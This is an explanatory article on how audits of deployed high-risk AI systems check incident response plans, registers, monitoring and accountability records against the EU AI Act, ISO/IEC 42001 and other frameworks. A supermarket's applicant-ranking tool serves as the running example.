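# How audits of deployed high-risk AI systems examine governance documents and incident response plans

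## What is audited, by whom, and which systems count as high-risk

An AI audit is a structured check of an AI system, or of the organisation that runs it, against requirements fixed in advance. When the system is already in use and its errors can deprive someone of a job, a loan or the right medical treatment, much of the audit consists of reading the organisation's documents. These set out how the organisation will monitor the system, what it will do when the system fails, and who is accountable for the result. The auditor checks whether the documents exist, are good enough, and are followed.

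### From criterion to finding

Most of the vocabulary of AI auditing comes from the auditing of management systems, meaning the policies, roles and processes by which an organisation controls an activity such as quality or finance. *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), published by ISO, the international federation of national standards bodies, defines an audit as a systematic and independent process that gathers objective evidence and determines how far that evidence fulfils the audit criteria. Evidence means records, statements of fact or other information that is relevant to the criteria and that someone else could verify. The criteria are the requirements against which auditors compare the evidence, and a finding is the result of that comparison. ISO calls an unmet requirement a "nonconformity"; where the requirement is a law, auditors usually write "non-compliance". A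 finding can also record a good practice, though in everyday use the word mostly means a shortfall.

If a software company develops a tool that ranks job applicants and sells it under its own name, the company is the provider under the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. A supermarket chain that buys the tool and uses it to shortlist people for its stores is the deployer.

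Suppose the supermarket has an incident response plan, which sets out who must do what, and by when, if someone suspects the tool of causing harm. Under the plan, a recruiter who suspects that the ranking disadvantages a group of applicants must record this in the incident register within two working days, and the head of recruitment must then decide whether to suspend the tool. The auditor uses these requirements as the criterion. In the register, they find an entry dated Thursday 12 March reporting that applicants with a career break have almost vanished from the top of the lists. The same recruiter had raised the same worry in an email to a colleague on Tuesday 3 March. The tool's logs show that it ranked applicants without interruption all month, and nobody can produce a record of a decision to suspend it or leave it running.

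The auditor therefore found that the entry due on 5 March was a week late, and found no evidence that the head of recruitment took the decision the plan requires. The auditor based each finding on a sentence in the plan and a dated record, or the lack of one, so the supermarket can check and dispute it. The supermarket could not do this if the auditor had written only that it "responds slowly to problems".

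The same evidence can lead to a different finding when auditors apply a different criterion. ISO allows auditors to draw criteria from management system standards, statutes and regulations, and the policies of the organisation or other interested parties, separately or in combination. If the supermarket's contract with the software company required notice of suspected bias within 24 hours, the recruiter's nine-day delay would breach the contract as well as the plan, and the breach of contract would be more serious.

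### Who does the auditing

ISO classifies audits by the auditor's relation to the organisation being audited. In an internal, or first-party, audit, an organisation audits itself or has someone do so on its behalf. If the supermarket hires a consultancy to examine the supermarket's own recruitment, the audit is still internal. In a customer, or second-party, audit, the auditor is a party with an interest in the organisation. For example, the supermarket would send people to examine the software company, usually under a right in the purchase contract. An independent body carries out a third-party audit, a group in which ISO includes certification, statutory and regulatory audits.

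Each arrangement has a weakness. Internal auditors can usually see everything, but they work for the people they judge. ISO lists independence among its seven principles of auditing, but in the 2018 edition of the guide it asked for independence from the audited activity only "wherever practicable" and accepted that small organisations might not manage it. A customer's auditors have a motive to find faults, but the supplier may claim that the training data is a trade secret. Certification bodies are formally independent, but the organisation seeking the certificate normally pays them.

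The provider of a hiring tool, such as the applicant-ranking tool, assesses its own conformity with the EU's AI Act, so the tool needs no outside audit before sale. Notified bodies, the independent bodies that member states authorise to assess AI systems, work within a fixed list of system types. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, includes only biometric systems from the Act's list of sensitive uses. An outsider examines the hiring tool provider's paperwork only if a customer insists, the provider seeks a voluntary certificate, or a public authority inspects. Where the same company or corporate group develops both the system and the general-purpose model beneath it, that authority is in most cases the AI Office at the European Commission. The AI Office can enter premises, copy records, question staff and appoint external auditors.

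### Model, system and organisation

"Auditing an AI" can mean examining the model, the system around it, or the organisation. For a tool that ranks job applicants, an engineer can test the model by feeding it pairs of CVs that are identical except for a career break and comparing the ranks. Someone else can review the system around the model, which includes the screen the recruiter sees, the button for overriding a rank, and the logs. A third person can examine the organisation, checking who has the authority to switch the tool off and whether that person ever sees the complaints.

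Good results on the model don't carry over to the rest of the system. The ranking may treat paired CVs alike while recruiters open only the first ten applications, so that tiny differences in score decide who gets an interview. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a case in which a hospital's AI system sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. When a respiratory outbreak changes the mix of patients, the provider retrains the model every night for about a month, adds fairness constraints and introduces a new kind of explanation for each decision. Meanwhile, the hospital's own engineers make further changes through a technical interface, outside the provider's direct oversight. Accuracy stays stable, but the explanations become useless to the clinicians who have to talk to patients' families, and some clinicians stop trusting the system. An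 accuracy test would miss these problems. To see what went wrong, an auditor would need a record of who changed what and who was supposed to approve it.

Audits of governance documents mainly examine the system and the organisation. They use records of model tests to check whether each test took place, who read the result, and what that person did next.

### Following the plan, and having a good one

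An auditor who finds that the supermarket followed its response plan has established compliance, but not adequacy, which is whether the plan was good enough. The plan could be too slow even if recruiters report every suspicion within the two working days it allows. In the weeks before Christmas, the tool might rank several thousand people in that time, and most of them would receive their rejection before anyone looked into the fault.

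Compliance is easier to judge than adequacy because the organisation has written the criteria itself. To judge adequacy, the auditor needs an external basis, such as a law, a standard, or an argument from the harm the tool could do. An audit that checks only compliance also rewards vague drafting. A plan that promises "appropriate action in a timely manner" is almost impossible to breach, while the supermarket can receive a finding for missing its two-day limit, so the more careful organisation can look worse.

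Auditors make a similar distinction when they examine a single control, meaning any measure meant to keep a risk in check. Design effectiveness is the adequacy of that one control, and operating effectiveness is compliance with it over time. Suppose the supermarket compares each month the shares of men and women whom the tool places in the top group. The control's design is effective if this comparison would reveal a problem when staff carry it out as written. At a small store with a dozen applicants a month it probably would not, because chance variation would hide any real difference. The control operates effectively if staff make the comparison throughout the period under audit. If the auditor asks for twelve monthly reports and receives nine, the control did not operate fully.

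The order matters because there is little point in collecting twelve reports from a comparison that could never have detected anything. An auditor can judge a design from a day's reading, but a tool that went live last week has no operating history, so a clean audit of it covers only the design. ISO defines effectiveness as the extent to which an organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves the planned results, which includes both design and operation. A reader who sees "effective" without further explanation in an audit report should ask which of the two the auditor tested.

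### Which systems the EU calls high-risk

In the AI Act, "high-risk" is a legal category that depends mainly on what a system is for. Classifying a system does not require measuring how often it fails. A system can enter the category in two ways.

The first is through Annex III, a list of sensitive uses in areas such as education, employment, credit, biometrics, law enforcement and border control. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives exam scoring, CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples. Point 4(a) is the entry relevant to the hiring tool. It covers systems for recruitment or selection, in particular those intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates", according to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

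One of the European Commission's published examples is a tool much like the supermarket's, which scores and ranks applicants for recruiters who can override it. The Commission classes it as high-risk even though recruiters make the final choice, because the rankings are a primary input to the decision. An exception for narrow procedural tasks covers software that only schedules interviews or confirms a bar membership number against an official register. A tool that ranks vacancies for a jobseeker, who alone sees the result, falls outside point 4(a), although it may use much the same technique as the employer's. The exceptions do not apply to systems that profile people, which is why the Commission counts automated background checks on applicants as high-risk.

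These readings carry weight, but the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. A provider who relies on an exception to claim that its system is not high-risk must write down its reasons before selling the system. This gives auditors a document to read, and the national authority may ask to see it.

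The second route to high-risk status is through Annex I, a list of EU product laws. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by those laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. The Commission gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example. The European Union narrowed this route in 2026. A component now counts only if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Serving convenience or efficiency is not enough. The same amendment largely removed machinery from the Act's direct scope. The Commission must instead write matching AI requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

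Other regimes define their categories differently. South Korea's AI Basic Act and the White House's rules for US federal agencies both use the term "high-impact", but they apply it to different sets of uses. Laws on "frontier" AI, such as California's, cover developers of the models trained with the most computing power, regardless of how those models are later used. A small CV-ranking tool can therefore be high-risk in Europe but fall outside a frontier law.

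### When the EU rules start to apply

The obligations for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, signed on 8 July 2026, moved them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline updated on 21 October 2026, gives the same dates. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management.

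For now, an auditor of the hiring tool cannot report a breach of the Act's high-risk obligations. The auditor can assess the supermarket's readiness for December 2027 or use criteria that already bind it, such as its contracts, its own policies and other laws.

Some systems will not come under the rules when the date arrives. If a provider lawfully put the first unit of a given type and model on the EU market before the relevant date, it may keep selling units without meeting the new obligations as long as the design stays the same. A significant design change after that date ends the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A supermarket that buys the ranking tool in 2028 may therefore get one that the high-risk rules don't yet cover, and the evidence for this is in the provider's records of sales and design changes.

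### The documents an auditor asks for

The names vary between organisations, and the provider and the deployer each hold only some of these, but the request usually covers the following:

- Incident response plan: who does what, and by when, once someone suspects the tool of causing or nearly causing harm.
- Incident register: the running record of incidents, with dates, classification, decisions and closure.
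- Monitoring plan: what the organisation measures while the tool is in use, how often, and which result obliges someone to act.
- Logs: the automatic trace of what the tool did, such as each ranking with its time and software version.
- Responsibility records: which post or person may approve, suspend or withdraw the tool.
- Risk file: the harms that the organisation foresaw, how serious it judged them, and what it did about each.
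- Change records: what someone altered in the tool, when, on whose approval, and with what checks.

The last item affects how far an auditor can rely on the others. Under the AI Act, a "substantial modification" of a high-risk system calls for a new conformity assessment, so someone has to judge whether the tool in use today is still the one the provider assessed. Ferrario proposes that a system remains the same if it keeps its function, the requirements that define its proper working, and the degree to which it meets them. Read strictly, this test would mean that almost any retraining creates a new system, though Ferrario leaves room for changes that the provider planned and documented in advance. He offers the test as a conceptual aid rather than a validated procedure. The same difficulty arises between two copies of a tool in use at the same time. The supermarket may run the ranking with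 settings that the software company never tested, and Ferrario finds no criterion in the Act for deciding whether evidence about one copy holds for the other.

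## The laws and standards that auditors check against

An auditor judging whether the supermarket's incident response plan is good enough needs criteria from outside the company. The main sources are the EU AI Act and the standards that support it, the international standard for AI management systems, and several voluntary frameworks. They differ in who does the audit and in whether a bad result can lead to a fine, a withheld certificate, or no consequence.

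### What the EU AI Act requires in writing

The Act puts most of its demands for governance documents in Article 17, which obliges the provider of a high-risk system to run a quality management system. The idea comes from manufacturing, where it means the written rules by which a company makes sure that its products come out as intended and that it reacts when one does not. The text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 17*, on the European Commission's help site for the Act, lists thirteen elements that the provider must cover in written policies, procedures and instructions. Four of them bear most directly on what happens after release:

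- Monitoring, point (h): the provider sets up, runs and maintains a post-market monitoring system, whose content Article 72 governs.
- Incident reporting, point (i): the provider has procedures for reporting serious incidents to the authorities under Article 73.
- Record-keeping, point (k): the provider has systems and procedures for keeping all relevant documentation and information.
- Accountability, point (m): the provider has a framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff for every element on the list.

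Point (m) has the broadest scope because its framework covers all the other points. A company may have a sound procedure for reporting incidents and still fall short if the framework makes nobody responsible for using it. Point (a) includes procedures for managing modifications, which produce change records, and point (j) covers communication with authorities and customers. If the supermarket writes to the software company about applicants with career breaks, the procedures under point (j) should determine who reads the message.

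Article 17 of the EU AI Act gives auditors little basis for judging whether a provider's procedures are adequate. It sets no deadline for staff to escalate a suspected incident inside the company, and it doesn't specify who must be able to withdraw the system. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, has published a guideline that goes through the article's elements one by one, but such guidance does not bind courts.

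Each provider also implements the elements in proportion to its size, but always with the rigour that compliance requires. In 2026 the European Union allowed all small and medium-sized firms, rather than only the very smallest, to meet certain elements in a simplified way. Firms with partner or linked enterprises cannot use this concession, so a large group cannot obtain it by placing its AI in a small subsidiary. The Commission must define which elements qualify.

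If banks and other financial institutions comply with the governance rules in financial services law, the AI Act treats them as having met Article 17, except for its requirements on risk management, post-market monitoring and incident reporting. An auditor of a bank that develops its own credit-scoring system would therefore check the accountability framework against financial law and the monitoring system against the AI Act.

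The separate technical documentation is meant to show that one particular system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight, whereas the quality management system describes how the company works. The technical documentation includes the post-market monitoring plan, so anyone who assesses the system before release should already have the plan. The incident-reporting procedure is part of the quality management system, so an auditor who requests only one of the two sets will miss some of what the provider has promised to do after release.

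The European Union also dropped its plan to make providers use a binding template for the monitoring plan. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for Annex III systems apply. Providers will have more room to fit the plan to their own organisation, but auditors will find missing parts harder to spot than they would have with a fixed layout.

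These requirements apply to the provider. The supermarket, as deployer, does not need a quality management system under the Act, so Article 17 is the wrong criterion for auditing it. Article 26 gives it fewer duties. It must follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the tool, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities.

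### Internal control or a notified body

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment. The Act contains two procedures for this.

Under the internal control procedure in Annex VI, the provider checks its own quality management system against Article 17 and its technical documentation against the requirements for the system. It also verifies that its development process and post-market monitoring match that documentation. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity and applies the CE marking. This procedure applies to the hiring tool and to every other use on the Annex III list except biometrics.

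The provider must keep the documents available for ten years after putting the system on the market, because an official investigating a complaint may be the first outsider to read them. If the authority finds a breach, it can order corrections or take the system off the market. A provider that breaks its obligations can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Annex VII* describes an assessment by a notified body. The provider submits a list of the AI systems that its quality management system covers, the technical documentation for each, documents on every element of Article 17, and a description of how it keeps the quality management system adequate and effective. The notified body decides whether the quality management system satisfies Article 17 and must give its reasons.

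The notified body also examines the system's technical documentation. Where relevant to the task, it gets full access to the training, validation and testing data. It can demand more evidence or further tests, and if the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself. It can access the trained model and its parameters only on a reasoned request, after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. It issues a certificate if the system conforms, and otherwise refuses in writing and explains why.

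The notified body then carries out periodic audits to confirm that the provider "maintains and applies" the quality management system. It gives the provider a report and may test certified systems again. These audits are the closest the Act comes to an outside check of operating effectiveness, but the annex sets no interval for them. The right of access covers the premises where the provider designs, develops and tests the system, but not the places where it is used, such as a police station or a shop. The notified body will learn about use mostly from the provider's own monitoring records, so weak monitoring also weakens the outside audit.

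Between audits, the provider must tell the notified body about intended changes to the quality system and about any change to the AI system that could affect its compliance. The notified body decides whether a supplement to the certificate is enough or the system needs a new assessment.

Two groups of systems face outside assessment. One is biometric systems: remote identification of people, categorisation of people by biometric data, and emotion recognition. Article 43 lets providers of these systems choose internal control instead if they have applied harmonised standards, or common specifications from the Commission, to all the relevant requirements. Most of the harmonised standards do not exist yet, so this option currently has little practical value.

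The other group is AI in products such as medical devices, lifts and toys. The provider follows the assessment procedure in the product's own law, and the AI requirements become part of that assessment. In 2026 the European Union corrected this rule so that the assessment also covers the Article 17 quality system and the periodic audits of Annex VII. Although officially a technical correction, the change matters for governance documents because it extends recurring outside audits to AI in regulated products. Where a product law lets manufacturers avoid third-party assessment by applying harmonised standards, they may still do so only if harmonised standards or common specifications also cover all the AI requirements for the system. A system that is both a regulated product and on the Annex III list follows the product route.

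When a system that the AI Office supervises needs a third-party assessment, the Office is responsible for the assessment but must hand the work to notified bodies. The provider pays the notified body directly. The Commission can withdraw the task from a notified body that performs it badly.

### The first harmonised standard

Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail that Article 17 lacks. The Commission requests them from the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to each one in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows such a standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities treat it as compliant with the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Following the standard is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow it has to show in another way that it meets those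 requirements.

EN 18286, on quality management systems, is the first standard to reach that stage. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October 2026, when the Commission published the reference through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as providing requirements and guidance for any organisation that provides AI systems, in any sector. A company can adopt the standard now and have auditors check against it, although Article 17 will not be binding until December 2027.

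The presumption covers only the requirements of the Act that are mapped to the standard's clauses in Annex ZA. The law firm CMS points to this annex in writing about the 2025 draft. A software company that follows EN 18286 can rely on the presumption when an authority questions its quality management system, but not to show that its ranking tool is accurate or treats applicants fairly.

The way these standards are developed has drawn criticism. In November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more transparency around the work of the standards organisations, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The request matters because Parliament and the Council passed an article that requires an accountability framework, but a private committee will largely decide how extensive that framework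 must be.

In the meantime, auditors have to translate the law into checks themselves. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) sorts the Act's obligations into eleven groups and lists checks for each. It labels each check as either a control, meaning a procedure or document, or a test of how the system behaves. Five of the seven checks for technical robustness are tests, but all seven for human oversight are controls, including the one that confirms an operator can take over from the system at any time. That label is hard to defend, because a written procedure is weak evidence that the override works, and an auditor would do better to watch someone use it.

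### ISO/IEC 42001 and what its certificate covers

Outside EU law, the best-known source of criteria is ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems that ISO and its counterpart for electrical standards, the IEC, published in 2023. Providers and deployers can both use it, so the supermarket could seek a certificate as well as the software company. Certification is voluntary unless a customer requires it.

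Three clauses in the main text require activities that produce much of the evidence auditors read. Clause 9.2 requires internal audits at planned intervals to establish whether the management system meets the standard and the organisation's own rules. Under clause 9.3, top management must review the system regularly and consider, among other things, audit results, monitoring results, and trends in nonconformities. Clause 10.2, on corrective action, requires an organisation that finds a nonconformity to deal with the consequences, look for the cause, check for similar problems elsewhere, act on the cause where necessary, and review whether the action worked.

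In the supermarket's case, adding the missing register entry would deal only with the one late report. Clause 10.2 would also require the supermarket to find out why the recruiter emailed a colleague instead of using the register, and whether recruiters in other stores do the same. If the cause was that nobody had shown the recruiters the register, the supermarket would train them and later check that reports were arriving on time.

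Annex A of the standard adds 38 controls. These bear on governance documents and incidents:

- A.3.2: the organisation defines and allocates roles and responsibilities for AI.
- A.3.3: people have a way to report concerns about the organisation's role with respect to an AI system.
- A.6.2.6: the organisation documents what the system's continuing operation needs, including monitoring, repairs and updates.
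- A.6.2.8: the organisation decides when the system must record event logs, at a minimum while it is in use.
- A.8.3: outsiders can report adverse impacts of the system.
- A.8.4: the organisation has a documented plan for communicating incidents to users.

The organisation chooses the controls it needs to address its risks and explains each inclusion and exclusion in a statement of applicability. Someone relying on a supplier's certificate should ask for that statement, because the certificate alone will not show whether the supplier left out a control, such as the one on event logs.

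A certificate's reliability depends on the body that issues it. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets general rules for bodies that certify any kind of management system, and ISO/IEC (2025) added rules for AI in ISO/IEC 42006. Accreditation bodies, usually one per country, check certifiers against both standards. The AI-specific rules cover conflicts of interest, the technical competence of the people involved, sampling across several sites, and remote audits. A mandatory annex governs audit time, and another gives example calculations. The rules on time matter because certification bodies compete on price, and the easiest way to offer a cheaper audit is to spend fewer days on it.

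Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the initial audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors study the documents and decide whether the organisation is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they examine whether the organisation has put the management system into practice and whether the system is effective. Auditors grade nonconformities as major or minor, and the organisation must resolve any major ones before it gets the certificate. People who took no part in the audit decide whether to grant certification. The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit at least once in each calendar year between full audits. A certification body may not certify a management system on which it consulted in the previous two years.

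Even a well-run certification leaves most questions about a particular system open. The auditors judge the management system within a stated scope by looking at samples. If the software company's certificate covers only its payroll products, the supermarket can learn nothing from it about the hiring tool. If the hiring tool is in scope, the auditors may have examined the records of a different product, or visited before the current version went live. The standard also sets no accuracy or bias threshold for the tool. ISO/IEC 17021-1 therefore forbids certified organisations to use the certification mark in a way that suggests a product conforms.

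An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not bring a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, since the EU has not cited ISO/IEC 42001 as a harmonised standard. Buscemi and colleagues note that the standard sets requirements for processes without specifying how to verify compliance with the Act. Organisations can still use much of the same paperwork for both. CEN's *prEN 18286*, the draft European quality standard, has annexes that relate it to ISO/IEC 42001 and to ISO 9001, the general quality management standard.

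### Frameworks that give no pass or fail

The AI Risk Management Framework comes from NIST, the US government's standards and measurement institute, which published version 1.0 in January 2023. It describes outcomes that an organisation should aim for, under four functions called GOVERN, MAP, MEASURE and MANAGE. Several of them concern incidents and monitoring directly:

- GOVERN 1.5: the organisation plans ongoing monitoring and periodic review of its risk management, with clear roles and a set frequency.
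- GOVERN 4.3: practices exist for testing AI, identifying incidents and sharing information.
- GOVERN 6.2: contingency processes exist for failures in high-risk data or AI systems from third parties.
- MANAGE 2.4: people know who is responsible for switching off a system that performs inconsistently with its intended use, and have the means to do it.
- MANAGE 4.1: the organisation carries out a plan for monitoring after deployment that includes incident response, recovery, and ways for users to appeal or override.
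- MANAGE 4.3: the organisation tells the relevant people about incidents, including affected communities, and documents how it tracks and responds to them.

MANAGE 2.4 goes further than many binding texts by requiring staff to understand their responsibilities. An auditor can check this only by talking to them. At the supermarket, the auditor would check whether the head of recruitment knew that suspending the tool was their decision.

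An organisation cannot pass or fail the NIST framework, because it chooses the outcomes that suit it, and NIST sets no thresholds and accredits no certifiers. Two companies can both truthfully state that they follow the framework while doing very different things. Auditors can use the framework as a criterion once an organisation commits to specific outcomes. NIST encourages companies to write a "target profile" of the outcomes they want to reach, and an auditor can compare that profile with what the company does. Any finding is then against the company's own commitment. A contract that obliges a supplier to achieve named outcomes similarly gives auditors a specific commitment to check.

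The AI Controls Matrix (2025), published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, contains 243 control objectives in 18 domains and comes with guidelines for auditing them. Much of it is drawn from the association's earlier matrix for cloud computing, including two controls that require organizations to have incident response plans and test them at planned intervals. Because these controls come from cloud security, a plan written for data breaches can satisfy them and still have no procedure for harms that involve no attacker or leak, such as a hiring system that ranks applicants lower for career breaks.

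The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published its AI accountability framework in June 2021. Its four parts cover governance, data, performance and monitoring, and give auditors questions and procedures for each practice. Under monitoring, for example, an agency should plan how it will monitor the system, define how much drift in the data or model it will accept, and document the results and any corrective action. Auditors can use the procedures to turn a general principle into a request for particular records. The framework creates no legal duty, so a GAO auditor who wants to report that an agency broke a rule must cite a rule from another source.

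The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international association, wrote its AI Auditing Framework for auditors inside organisations. The framework divides the work between the governing body, management and internal audit, and helps auditors decide where to look and whom to question. But auditors still take most of their criteria from the organisation's own policies and the laws that apply to it.

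### Medical devices and automated driving

In two sectors, outside audits of incident and monitoring procedures already bind companies that use AI in their products.

Most diagnostic software sold in the EU needs a notified body's approval under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017. The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality management system at least once every twelve months and makes an unannounced visit at least once every five years. Manufacturers usually build that system on ISO 13485, the quality standard for medical devices, which requires procedures for handling complaints, reporting to regulators, warning users about faulty devices, and taking corrective action. An auditor can trace a hospital's complaint through the files to see who assessed it, whether the manufacturer reported it, and what changed as a result. From August 2028, this assessment will also cover the AI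 Act's requirements for devices that count as high-risk AI.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration made ISO 13485 the core of its quality rules on 2 February 2026. It also ended an exemption that had kept internal audit reports and management reviews out of routine inspections. Inspectors can now see what a company's internal auditors found and whether management acted on it. But internal auditors may write more cautiously if they expect a regulator to read their reports. A shared programme lets one audit serve regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States, and it has its own scheme for grading findings.

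Since 2021, UN Regulation No. 157 has governed systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver steering. A national authority must approve the system before sale, and the approval includes an audit of the manufacturer's safety management system. The manufacturer must show that it monitors safety-relevant incidents after the cars are on the road, reports critical ones to the authority, and carries out regular independent audits of its processes. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles require a similar audit.

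Regulation No. 157 covers only a narrow kind of automation. In January 2026 the UN working party on automated vehicles approved a draft regulation for automated driving systems in general and sent it to its parent body, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, for a vote planned for June 2026. The draft combines an audit of the manufacturer's safety management system with an examination of its safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough. UN vehicle regulations bind only the countries that apply them. The United States does not apply them and lets manufacturers certify their own compliance with federal vehicle standards.

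### One requirement across the sources

Most sources require procedures for handling or reporting incidents, but only the Cloud Security Alliance's matrix expressly requires a test of the incident response plan. To support a finding that an organisation "has no tested incident response plan" under the other sources, an auditor would have to argue that an untested plan is inadequate, or show that the organisation committed to testing in its own policy.

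| Source | What it requires on incidents | Is a test of the plan an express requirement? | Who checks, and with what result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 17 | Written procedures for reporting serious incidents | No | Provider itself or a notified body before sale; authorities later, with fines possible |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Plan for communicating incidents to users; corrective action | No | Certification body; certificate granted or refused |
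| NIST framework | Incident response within the monitoring plan; documented tracking and recovery | No | Anyone; no pass or fail |
| Cloud Security Alliance matrix | Incident response plan | Yes, at planned intervals | The company itself or an outside auditor; assessment against each control |
| GAO framework | Monitoring plan; record of corrective actions | No | Government auditors; findings and recommendations |
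| Institute of Internal Auditors framework | Whatever the organisation's policies and applicable laws require | Only if those policies or laws require it | Internal auditors; report to management and the board |
| ISO 13485, medical devices | Complaint handling, reporting to regulators, user warnings, corrective action | No | Notified body or regulator; approval at stake |
| UN Regulation No. 157, lane keeping | Monitoring of incidents on the road; reports to the authority | No, but regular internal audits of the processes | National approval authority; approval at stake |

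## How an auditor tests a document against practice

To check whether the supermarket follows its incident response plan, an auditor needs evidence that doesn't come from the people who wrote the plan, such as emails, logs, complaints and answers from people who use the tool. Auditors in finance, aviation and medical devices developed most of the techniques, and *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) combined them into a method for auditing AI.

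Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, proposed a five-stage audit method for a company's own staff to use before launch. Auditors settle the purpose of the audit (scoping), find out who built the system and how (mapping), gather the documents (artifact collection), test the system, and reflect on the results. The paper illustrates the method with two invented projects, a screening tool for child abuse and a camera that takes a photo when someone smiles, but does not test it in a real audit. The method puts interviews before document collection. An auditor of a tool already in use has reason to reverse that order, because the interviews can then cover gaps in the documents.

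### Scope, criteria and the document request

The auditor and the supermarket first agree which tool, stores, months and obligations the audit covers. Detailed legal rules for this step exist in a neighbouring field, the yearly audits of very large online platforms and search engines. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), the platform and the auditor sign an agreement that lists every obligation under audit, the contact points for requesting data, the dates, and a procedure for settling disputes. They attach it to the audit report, where readers can check what they left out. Each audit period must start no later than the end of the previous one, so no month goes unaudited.

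Before starting work, the auditor must also write down the criteria, the planned tests and the size of shortfall they will tolerate, and must report any later changes. Otherwise, an auditor who found several late register entries could then reinterpret a deadline of two working days as about a week. The regulation does not remove the weakness of self-written criteria, however, because the auditor derives them from the benchmarks the platform uses to monitor its own compliance.

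For the hiring tool, the auditor next asks for every version of the response plan in force during the period and an export of the whole register, because the supermarket could choose its own evidence if it supplied only some entries. Original files are more useful than PDF copies, which usually lack the editing history.

The supermarket, and even the software company, may be unable to get some of the evidence. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank on a recruitment system built on another firm's general-purpose model. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, they report that the company selling such a system may lack the technical information it needs to demonstrate compliance. The auditor should record the missing evidence as a limit on the audit.

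### Reading, interviewing and following one case

An auditor reading for gaps compares each document with the criteria and then with the other documents. The second comparison often reveals more. The supermarket's plan requires a decision by the head of recruitment, but the register may have no field for recording it. Or the tool may send its alerts to a mailbox that the plan doesn't mention. Auditors usually work from a checklist, and Raji and colleagues advise against yes/no questions because they turn the exercise into box-ticking. "Describe how you decide that a ranking looks wrong" gets more information from a recruiter than "Do you monitor the rankings?"

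The auditor interviews recruiters in the stores as well as the compliance team, and asks them, without the plan in front of them, what they did the last time something looked odd. A recruiter who answers "I emailed Anna" has described the procedure people actually follow, even if it differs from the written one.

The auditor then follows one case from beginning to end, which financial auditors call a walkthrough. *AS 2201*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US board that oversees auditors of listed companies, describes it as following a transaction from its origin to the company's financial records, using the same documents and technology that the staff use. At each important step, the auditor asks the people involved what they understand the procedure to require.

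In the supermarket, the auditor could follow the report about applicants with career breaks. The auditor sits with the recruiter who made it, watches them open the register and press "save", and sees where the entry goes. Suppose it goes to a shared mailbox that the previous head of recruitment used to read. Then no one who could suspend the tool would have heard about the problem, even though the plan looked complete. The PCAOB considers walkthroughs ordinarily sufficient for judging whether a control's design is effective. Depending on the risk, they can also provide enough evidence that a control operates, but a single case is weak evidence of how the other reports that year were handled.

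A second walkthrough can follow an application. Punzi and colleagues divide AI-assisted screening into five stages: the software extracts facts from the CV, converts them into numbers, scores the applicant and draws up a shortlist, and then a person decides. If the software drops the career break or records it as "no experience" at the extraction stage, the recruiters overseeing the final stage won't notice unless they open the original CV.

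### What each kind of evidence can show

The PCAOB ranks tests of a control by how much evidence they ordinarily produce, from least to most: asking people, watching them work, inspecting documents, and re-performance, in which the auditor carries out the control again. Asking people is never enough by itself to conclude that a control is effective.

Observation ranks below reading records because people follow procedures more carefully with an auditor in the room, and an hour's observation covers only that hour, while dated records can cover a year. The ranking also comes from the auditing of accounts, where invoices and bank statements often originate outside the company. Most governance documents, however, come from the people under audit, so it makes sense to separate what somebody wrote from what a system recorded automatically.

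| Evidence | Example from the hiring tool | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | The head of recruitment recalls deciding to leave the tool running | How that person understands their role, and where to look next | That they took the decision, or when |
| Document | A signed note of the decision | What someone put in writing and, if the date is reliable, when | That anyone acted on it |
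| System record | The log of rankings, with times and software versions | What the tool did | Why people let it continue, or anything the software does not log |
| Auditor's own observation or test | The auditor watches a recruiter suspend the tool in a test environment | That the step works now | That staff could or did do it in March |

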